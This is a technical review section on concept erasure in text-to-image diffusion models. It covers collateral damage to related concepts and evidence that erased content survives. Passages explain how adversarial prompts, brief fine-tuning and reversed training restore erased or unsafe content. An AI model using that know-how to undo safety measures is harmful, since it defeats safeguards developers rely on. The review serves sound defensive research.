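| Method | Target absent, direct prompts | Target drawn, indirect prompts | Neighbour score | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 58.7% | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 | 89.2 |
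| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 | 70.8 |

STEREO is a fine-tuning method that looks for text vectors that still produce the target, then suppresses all the directions they span. It left the target in few pictures but lost most of the neighbouring concepts. SEOT leaves the weights alone and adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation. It kept most neighbouring concepts, but the target still appeared in a quarter of the pictures from indirect prompts. SEOT preserves neighbours well partly because it changes very little. With "dog" as the target, indirect prompts produced dogs in 30% of pictures after SEOT's edit, compared with 27% before.

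None of the thirteen methods both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures and scored above 80 on neighbours. The damage was mostly limited to neighbours, since all methods except STEREO scored above 85 on the controls.

STEREO's neighbour score also fell as κ rose, from 31.96 for castles to 1.81 for dogs. To fill the gap between castles and dogs, the researchers tested four methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. The average neighbour score fell from 65.0 for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for cars (κ = 0.83). This decline was in the predicted direction, but it was small given that the overlap more than doubled.

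### Labradors are dogs

The neighbours in this study include many things that a developer would want to erase along with the target. The next table separates them:

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours that belong to the target | Other neighbours | STEREO's neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | None | 1.81 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub | Koala | 13.75 |
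| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, stallion, foal | Donkey, zebra, mule | 14.71 |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten | Lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.60 |
| Castle | 0.27 | Keep | Fortress, palace, citadel, manor, cathedral | 31.96 |

Erasing dogs from a model should also erase labradors, because labradors are dogs. STEREO's score of 1.81 is therefore closer to a success than a failure, although the study counts it as the worst damage. The score falls steadily as the share of true members of the erased category rises, so we can't tell from these five targets whether overlap or membership is responsible.

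Membership in the erased category also inflates κ. Mares are horses, and they alone cover 78% of the horse region, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. For the animals that should survive erasure, the overlap with "horse" must be between 0.41 and 0.81.

The losses for cats and castles are harder to justify because most of their neighbouring concepts belong in the preserve set. STEREO removed roughly 70% of the original model's ability to draw these neighbours.

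### What overlap leaves unexplained

A lower bound can't explain heavy damage where κ is low. When the target was "castle", AdvUnlearn removed it from every picture generated from a direct prompt and from 99% of those generated from an indirect one, yet its neighbour score was 83.1 to STEREO's 32.0. Averaged over all targets, RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion also left less of the target than STEREO did on indirect prompts, and they kept about three times as many neighbours. So most of STEREO's damage comes from its design. STEREO was designed to withstand deliberate attempts to recover the target. These tests don't measure that resistance, so the damage may be a trade-off for it.

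The researchers argue that STEREO operates close to the bound, because its results imply nearly the same L for every target (0.0032 to 0.0035). Their measurements for cats make this doubtful. AdvUnlearn left no cats and STEREO left them in 7% of pictures, yet AdvUnlearn moved the neighbours' activations less than half as far (110 units compared with 234). Both methods can be near the bound only if L differs between them, in which case the bound is of little use for comparing methods.

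The distance activations move is also a poor predictor of visible damage. When the target was "dog", ESD and STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by similar amounts (235 and 257 units), but ESD's neighbour score was 93.5 and STEREO's was 1.81. ESD scored higher on the neighbours of dogs than on those of castles (83.0), though it also erased dogs less completely than castles.

Another problem is that κ depends on where and when one measures it:

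| Layer | Step | κ for castle | κ for dog | Dog relative to castle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 25 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| Middle | 10 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| Later layer, also used to measure movement | 25 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| Still later layer | 25 | 0.00 | 0.88 | – |

The ranking of the targets was fairly stable across six layers and three steps, and the researchers base their claims on that ranking. But the figure of 3.3 comes from a single layer and step, which they chose partly because that layer separates castles from animals most clearly. At the last layer in the table, the bound would allow a developer to erase castles without any damage.

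Evidence for newer models is more limited. On Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers tested only ESD, with three targets. The neighbour score fell as κ rose, as predicted: 90.9 for cats (κ = 0.65), 85.0 for castles (κ = 0.72) and 77.1 for dogs (κ = 0.92). Three targets would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Castles were the example of a well-separated concept in the older model but have a high κ here, so a developer would have to estimate κ again for every model.

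FLUX has no separate cross-attention layer to measure. A substitute estimate was near 1 for everything, including 0.99 for aeroplanes and teapots, so it is uninformative. ESD still damaged neighbours badly on FLUX, with scores between 36 and 41 for dogs, cats and castles, while the controls stayed above 95. Castles scored only slightly higher than dogs. FLUX's text encoder can't be the obvious cause, because κ estimated from T5's text vectors was 0 for all five targets.

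When ESD was used to erase dogs, its neighbour score fell from 93.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 77.1 on XL and 35.6 on FLUX, although it removed about the same share of dogs each time. Each model required different layers and training settings, which may explain some of the decline. Still, there is no sign that erasure does less damage to related content in newer models.

### Stars, people and fresh water

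Besides things that look like the target or belong to the same category, erasure can also remove things that merely appear in the same pictures. For example, erasing Van Gogh's style also removes stars from some models. Stars don't resemble his brushwork, but they appear in *The Starry Night*, one of his best-known paintings.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, call these benign concepts CARE concepts and propose a way to measure their loss. They choose one for each target, such as "stars" for Van Gogh, and the edited model generates images from prompts such as "a calm depiction of stars". CLIP then compares each image with the word "stars" and with 80 unrelated object names. The CARE score is the share of images for which "stars" is the best match.

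The study covers three targets, with people as the companion of nudity and fresh water as the companion of the tench, a freshwater fish:

| Method | Stars, after erasing Van Gogh | People, after erasing nudity | Fresh water, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| SPM | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ESD | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
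| MACE | 0.05 | 0.95 | – |

MACE preserved people almost perfectly but lost nearly all stars, so a method that preserves one related concept may not preserve another. The loss didn't show up in MACE's FID after erasing Van Gogh, which was 12.6, better than the unedited model's 14.1.

This damage probably has the same cause as the indirect prompts described above. A model that draws a horse for "jockey" has learned that the two go together, so a method that thoroughly erases horses has to change how the model responds to "jockey", and may make its pictures of jockeys worse. After SPM was used to erase nudity, the model still drew people nearly as well as the unedited model did, but 14% of pictures still contained nudity. A developer who erases firearms would do well to check that the model can still draw soldiers, police officers and hunters, although nobody appears to have published such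 a test.

The CARE score agrees well with human judgement. People looked for the companions in the generated pictures, and their counts had a correlation of 0.905 with the scores. But some scores changed considerably when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model. AdvUnlearn's score for people rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of all, and the unedited model's fell from 0.97 to 0.47. Kim and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent between CLIP and SigLIP, but these figures contradict that.

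ReCARE, a proposed remedy, automatically finds the benign concepts that accompany a target. It generates 500 pictures of the target and uses CLIP to pick the words that fit them best. It then discards the words closest to the target, such as "naked", and those with no clear connection to it. Training must leave the remaining 40 to 70 concepts unchanged. The whole process takes about half an hour. ReCARE scored 0.90 for stars, 0.94 for people and 0.97 for fresh water, while the three targets no longer appeared in response to ordinary prompts for them.

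These scores somewhat overstate ReCARE's performance, because "stars" and "person" are among the words its training explicitly protected. The choice of protected word also matters. In a trial with STEREO, protecting "person" left people in 64% of the pictures that should show one, while protecting "figure" left them in 92%.

### Protecting the most sensitive concepts

ReCARE protects what appears alongside the target, while other methods try to protect whatever the edit damages most. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) began by measuring which concepts erasure damages. Erasing "garbage truck" made images of boats, cars and buses worse but hardly affected "a photo", so earlier methods achieved little by protecting neutral text of this kind.

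Their method, adversarial preservation, looks for the most endangered concept again before every training step. With a weight λ, training minimises

‖ε_new(target) − ε(neutral text)‖² + λ‖ε_new(c_a) − ε(c_a)‖²

The first term erases the target. The second pulls the predictions for c_a, the concept whose predictions have changed most so far, back towards their original values. The search for c_a is limited to real words because a search over arbitrary text vectors quickly arrives at a plain background in the target's colours.

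*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team, changed the anchor as well. The team built a graph of 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, then erased concepts one at a time and measured the damage to all the others with 500 pictures each. Strong damage was mostly limited to the erased concept's group, which agrees with the high control scores in the entanglement study. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, which were damaged whatever the target was. The unedited model drew each correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model has barely learned may be generally fragile. Erasing "gun" did little damage to the 25 concepts, but none of them resembles a gun.

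The least harmful anchor that still erased the target was a close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. A synonym did less damage but failed to erase the target. The team's method, AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), automatically finds such an anchor during training, as a mixture of a few words, and protects it from change. *SELECT* later presented a similar view of sibling anchors.

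Both papers erased five of the field's ten customary object classes at once and tried to keep the other five. These are averages over four choices of classes:

| Method | Erased classes recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept ablation | 1.6% | 44.2% |
| MACE | 0.7% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial preservation | 1.4% | 55.2% |
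| AGE | 1.9% | 73.6% |

Adversarial preservation improved on the best older method by about eight percentage points, and AGE came within five points of the unedited model. This is a large gain with almost no loss of erasure. But the tested classes have little in common, so the test mainly measures damage to distant concepts. When erasing artists' styles, AGE kept other styles slightly better than adversarial preservation did but erased the target slightly less.

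AGE did less well when Kim and colleagues tested it. Tench still appeared in 64% of pictures after AGE tried to erase it, down from 97%, although tench is one of the ten classes in AGE's own test. AGE's CARE score for fresh water was high, at 0.95, probably because it had changed the model so little. For targets that AGE did erase, the scores were 0.75 for stars and 0.79 for people, no better than ESD's.

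Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) adds small trained gates to the attention layers. The gates are meant to act only on the target concept, and an extra training term penalises changes to other concepts. In the entanglement study, CPE removed the target from 99.6% of pictures generated from direct prompts and scored 71.9 on neighbouring concepts. RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion removed about as much but scored only 56.1 and 58.8 on neighbours. AdvUnlearn, which is designed mainly to resist difficult prompts, scored 71.5 and erased nearly as much as CPE. CPE scored 99.6 on the controls, which suggests that its remaining damage is almost entirely confined to neighbouring concepts.

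When a test erases one dog breed, the neighbouring concepts are not part of the target, because a developer who erases one breed wants to keep the others. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on breeds and flowers in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, NLCE, weakens the target's direction in the attention layers, adds back the part the target shares with its neighbours, and blanks out image features only where traces of the target remain.

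NLCE and RECE both removed the Bluetick, a hound, from all pictures. Relative to the unedited model, NLCE kept 75.9% of the other breeds and RECE kept 73.3%. For the Chesapeake Bay retriever, NLCE kept 79.1% and RECE only 61.5%, but NLCE left the target in 16% of pictures and RECE left it in none. Results for camellias were similar. NLCE kept 84.2% of the other flowers and RECE kept 70.2%, but camellias remained in 12% of NLCE's pictures. The scores for the targets move in steps of four percentage points, which suggests only about 25 pictures per target. NLCE's best result was for the alpine sea holly, a flower. Both methods removed it completely, and NLCE kept 82.1% of the other flowers compared with 64.9% for RECE, but Safe Latent Diffusion also removed it completely and kept 81.6%.

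## Whether erased content can return

Erasing Pikachu from a model can also stop it from drawing bananas, yet leave it able to draw Pikachu. If he no longer appears when a prompt names him, the model may only have lost the link between the name and the character. An unedited diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a gibberish prompt such as "asdf hjasfk". A model edited to erase dogs likewise draws something coherent for "dog", and that picture can't show whether the model has lost the ability to draw dogs or only the meaning of the word.

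### Losing the word or losing the dog

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind MACE) describes two ways erasure could work. An edit can interfere with guidance, the factor p(c | x)^α in the earlier formula, or it can lower p(x), the unconditional likelihood of pictures that show the target.

Suppose 1% of the images a model generates without a prompt show dogs. An edit that only interferes with guidance leaves that share at 1%, but prompting with "dog" no longer raises it. An edit that lowers the unconditional likelihood of dogs pushes the share towards zero. The word "dog" may then still steer the model, but only to the nearest thing it can generate, perhaps a wolf.

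To tell these apart, Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artistic styles as targets. Some of their probes give the edited model visual context, by having it fill in a hidden part of a picture of the target or finish a picture that the original model began. Another adds extra noise during generation so that the process explores more widely. The final version of the study, with more than 100,000 generated pictures, also uses a small classifier to steer generation towards the target. Lastly, the team looked at what each model draws in place of the target as the edit gets stronger.

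The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target and how often it recognised unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the network to predict the noise in pictures of the target poorly. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to draw the target more readily, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction.

| Method | Prompt names the target | Original model drew the first 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
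|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

The test with unfinished pictures is the most informative. The original model does the first fifth of the work on each picture, so it accounts for part of the result. But all the edited models started from the same point, and the one edited with gradient ascent turned only 3% of these pictures into the target, compared with 62% for the one edited with UCE. The UCE model can therefore still draw most of these targets when something other than the word triggers it.

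The figures for extra noise are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts, so 30.7% is not a rate for single pictures. Some of the effect does appear with the ordinary amount of randomness that many generation programs add. At that setting, the classifier recognised the target in 13% to 21% of cases for ESD and UCE, compared with almost none under the fully deterministic setting. The test with hidden regions is of little use for comparing methods, because the classifier had access to the rest of the picture and recognised the target 62% to 69% of the time whichever method the team had used.

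Lu and colleagues conclude that most erasure methods steer the model away from a concept without removing it. Gradient ascent and STEREO withstood added noise best but also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Some methods don't fit neatly into either category, steering away or removal. The task vector model, for example, resisted most probes but could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

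### How later training brings a concept back

Ordinary training can restore an erased concept even when no researcher is probing for it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this effect concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts with seven methods, then fine-tuned each edited model on random images from the same domain that excluded the erased concepts. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities.

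These are the results for six of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the share of erased content that the detectors found before and after the extra training:

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0.0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
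| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0.0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0.0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

This is strong evidence that the erased concepts had survived, because the new images did not contain them. A model can't learn Jennifer Aniston's face from pictures of other people, so it must have kept both her face and some link to her name.

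UCE hardly changed, although it did worst with the unfinished pictures. These results are compatible because UCE leaves the ability to draw the concept in place but maps its name directly to something general, such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this direct mapping makes UCE stable. For unsafe content, UCE had removed so little that hardly anything could return. EraseDiff did enormous damage to composition in the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, yet the erased objects still came back almost completely, so heavy damage to a model does not show that the target is permanently gone.

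Other celebrities are about as close to an erased celebrity as anything could be, though the study calls the new images seemingly unrelated. The Iron Man figures are also rough. They move in steps of one in 30, which suggests about 30 pictures per method, so 10% would be three pictures. The team could not test longer lists of characters because erasing more than one badly damaged the characters that should stay. That limitation may matter more than these figures to a developer who wants to block characters as a category.

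Erased concepts can return after little further training. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps with 250 images were enough for them to start reappearing. Erased objects also appeared in images when the prompt hadn't asked for them. For example, after MACE had erased cars from one model, the retrained model generated a car when prompted for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues found such cases with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD.

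Some simple arithmetic shows how harmless training could undo an edit. Suppose that erasing one celebrity changed two weights by (−3, 0), and that later training on other faces changes them by (2, 1). The later change has nothing to do with the erased person, but it cancels two thirds of the edit. For a simplified, linear diffusion model, Suriyakumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on G, the size of the training signal in the erased directions:

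G ≥ 2 √(1 − α) · √γ

Here α is high when little noise covers the picture, and γ measures how far the later training overlaps with the erased directions. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable wherever there is any overlap. The bound is weaker than this conclusion, because γ is the smallest overlap among the directions the later training uses. If even one of them is perpendicular to the erased directions, γ is zero and the bound does not guarantee any resurgence.

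Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, studied fine-tuning on harmless data unrelated to the suppressed content. This training still often broke the safeguards, including those from AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE. The same kind of failure occurred on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so it is not limited to the oldest models. For most methods that were strong to begin with, training a LoRA weakened the safeguards less than training all the weights.

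### Restoring a concept on purpose

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, retrained edited models deliberately. They erased ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE. Then they tried to restore each one, either by training the model on a small set of pictures of it or by reversing the direction of ESD's training. The average recognition rates for the objects were:

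| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After training on pictures | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed training | 76.7% | 48.8% |

In a timed test with cassette players, training on pictures took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card and reversed training about six.

The study shows that erased concepts can be recovered with little training. Its evidence that the concepts were dormant is weaker, because it has no control model that had never learned them. Training on pictures of a golf ball can teach a model what one looks like whether or not it had learned this before, just as Ren and colleagues taught painters' styles to a model trained on almost no art. In the reversed training, the formula appears to take the training signal from the original model, although the text describes signals within the edited one. If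 the formula is right, the procedure may have copied the concept from the original model instead of recovering it from the edited one.

The averages also hide some odd cases. After UCE, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 68.5% of pictures, and training on more pictures of golf balls lowered this to 15.0%. For styles, training on pictures after ESD raised the average CLIP similarity between picture and style description to 0.67, about three times the original model's 0.22, with Caravaggio reaching 0.97. CLIP similarities between pictures and text are normally far lower, so these scores probably reflect a fault in the measurement or overfitting and are poor evidence that the model relearned the styles.

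### Making erasure last

Some newer methods prepare the model for later training. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) simulates that training during erasure, including attempts to teach the target again, and adjusts the weights so that relearning fails. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) says the method does this by making related benign concepts degrade when someone retrains the model. This damage occurs whether the person retraining it wants to restore Iron Man or has a legitimate project. The method also takes about two hours on expensive hardware.

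Aladawi and colleagues' own method, which takes about six minutes, first records the directions of the network's activations for harmless concepts that look like the target, such as pearls and eggs for golf balls. It then trains the edited model for another 100 steps, removing the part of each weight update that lies along those directions. They tested models by fine-tuning them on a series of other concepts, starting with those closest to the target. They counted the erased concept as revived when recognition reached 30% and the CLIP score was close to the original model's.

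The extra step lowered peak recognition of Van Gogh's style after ESD-u from 71.4% to 28.6%. Aladawi and colleagues call this complete protection, but it is only just below their threshold. Golf balls still returned after ESD-u, at checkpoint 4 instead of checkpoint 1, and the extra step made no difference after ESD-x. Pearls and eggs protected against the return of golf balls better than tennis balls and footballs did, so visual resemblance mattered more than category.

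The paper claims that later training cannot undo the erasure, but the method restricts only the developer's own 100 training steps, and anyone who downloads the model can train it without that restriction. The choice of erasure method had a larger effect than the hardening, since neither concept returned after erasure with Receler, even without hardening.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erased but Recoverable* that researchers should test "erasure persistence" alongside removal and preservation. Their method, SHACE, identifies attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that hardly change when someone fine-tunes the original model. It makes the edit outside those heads, because later training tends to pull stable heads back towards their original behaviour. Li and colleagues report better resistance to recovery, and one of their test concepts is "gun", which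 few erasure studies include. They criticise an earlier method, ResAlign, for depending on a sample of likely training procedures. SHACE also uses such a sample to choose its heads, so an unfamiliar kind of training could defeat it too.

### Open weights and hosted models

A developer who releases a model's weights can't control what users do with them, and much of what users do is harmless fine-tuning. A test at release can't show what the model will draw after a user has taught it a house style. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether responsibility then lies with the developer, who may have promised a model without certain content, or with the user, who unknowingly restored it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that edited weights can also reveal which concepts a developer removed, and how many.

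Users of a hosted model can't retrain it in private, but the company may undo its own erasure when it later trains the model on new pictures. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, training a hosted model on a customer's images and keeping the weights to themselves. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that suppressed content can re-emerge this way even when the company controls the process and the images are benign. Alam and colleagues add that the pictures stay as good as before, so nobody may notice. A company can repeat its erasure tests after every update, erase again if necessary, and keep a filter on the finished image, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

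### What reversible erasure is still good for

Most people who ask for a plumber and get Mario have not fine-tuned the model, so it makes little difference to them whether the model has lost Mario or only stopped connecting him with the prompt. In tests by Moon and colleagues, UCE removed almost all famous characters from the pictures, a large benefit even if the characters remain in the weights. The benefit is less certain after fine-tuning, when erased objects can reappear in response to unrelated prompts.

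Erasure also raises the effort for people who do want the content. Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *M-ErasureBench* that inputs crafted to bring out erased content often succeed. In Moon and colleagues' tests, however, adversarial prompts produced unsafe content 36% to 54% of the time with six of seven methods, compared with 80% for the unedited model. Retraining a model to restore the content takes a graphics card, some skill and a few minutes. This will deter casual users, but one person can retrain the model and publish it for everyone else.

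How much the extra effort is worth depends on the category. A user needs only a few film stills to restore Iron Man, but would already need a usable weapon design to restore it from pictures, so that route adds little danger. Resurgence would be more worrying, because it could bring back a design the user did not have. No published experiment appears to have tested this.
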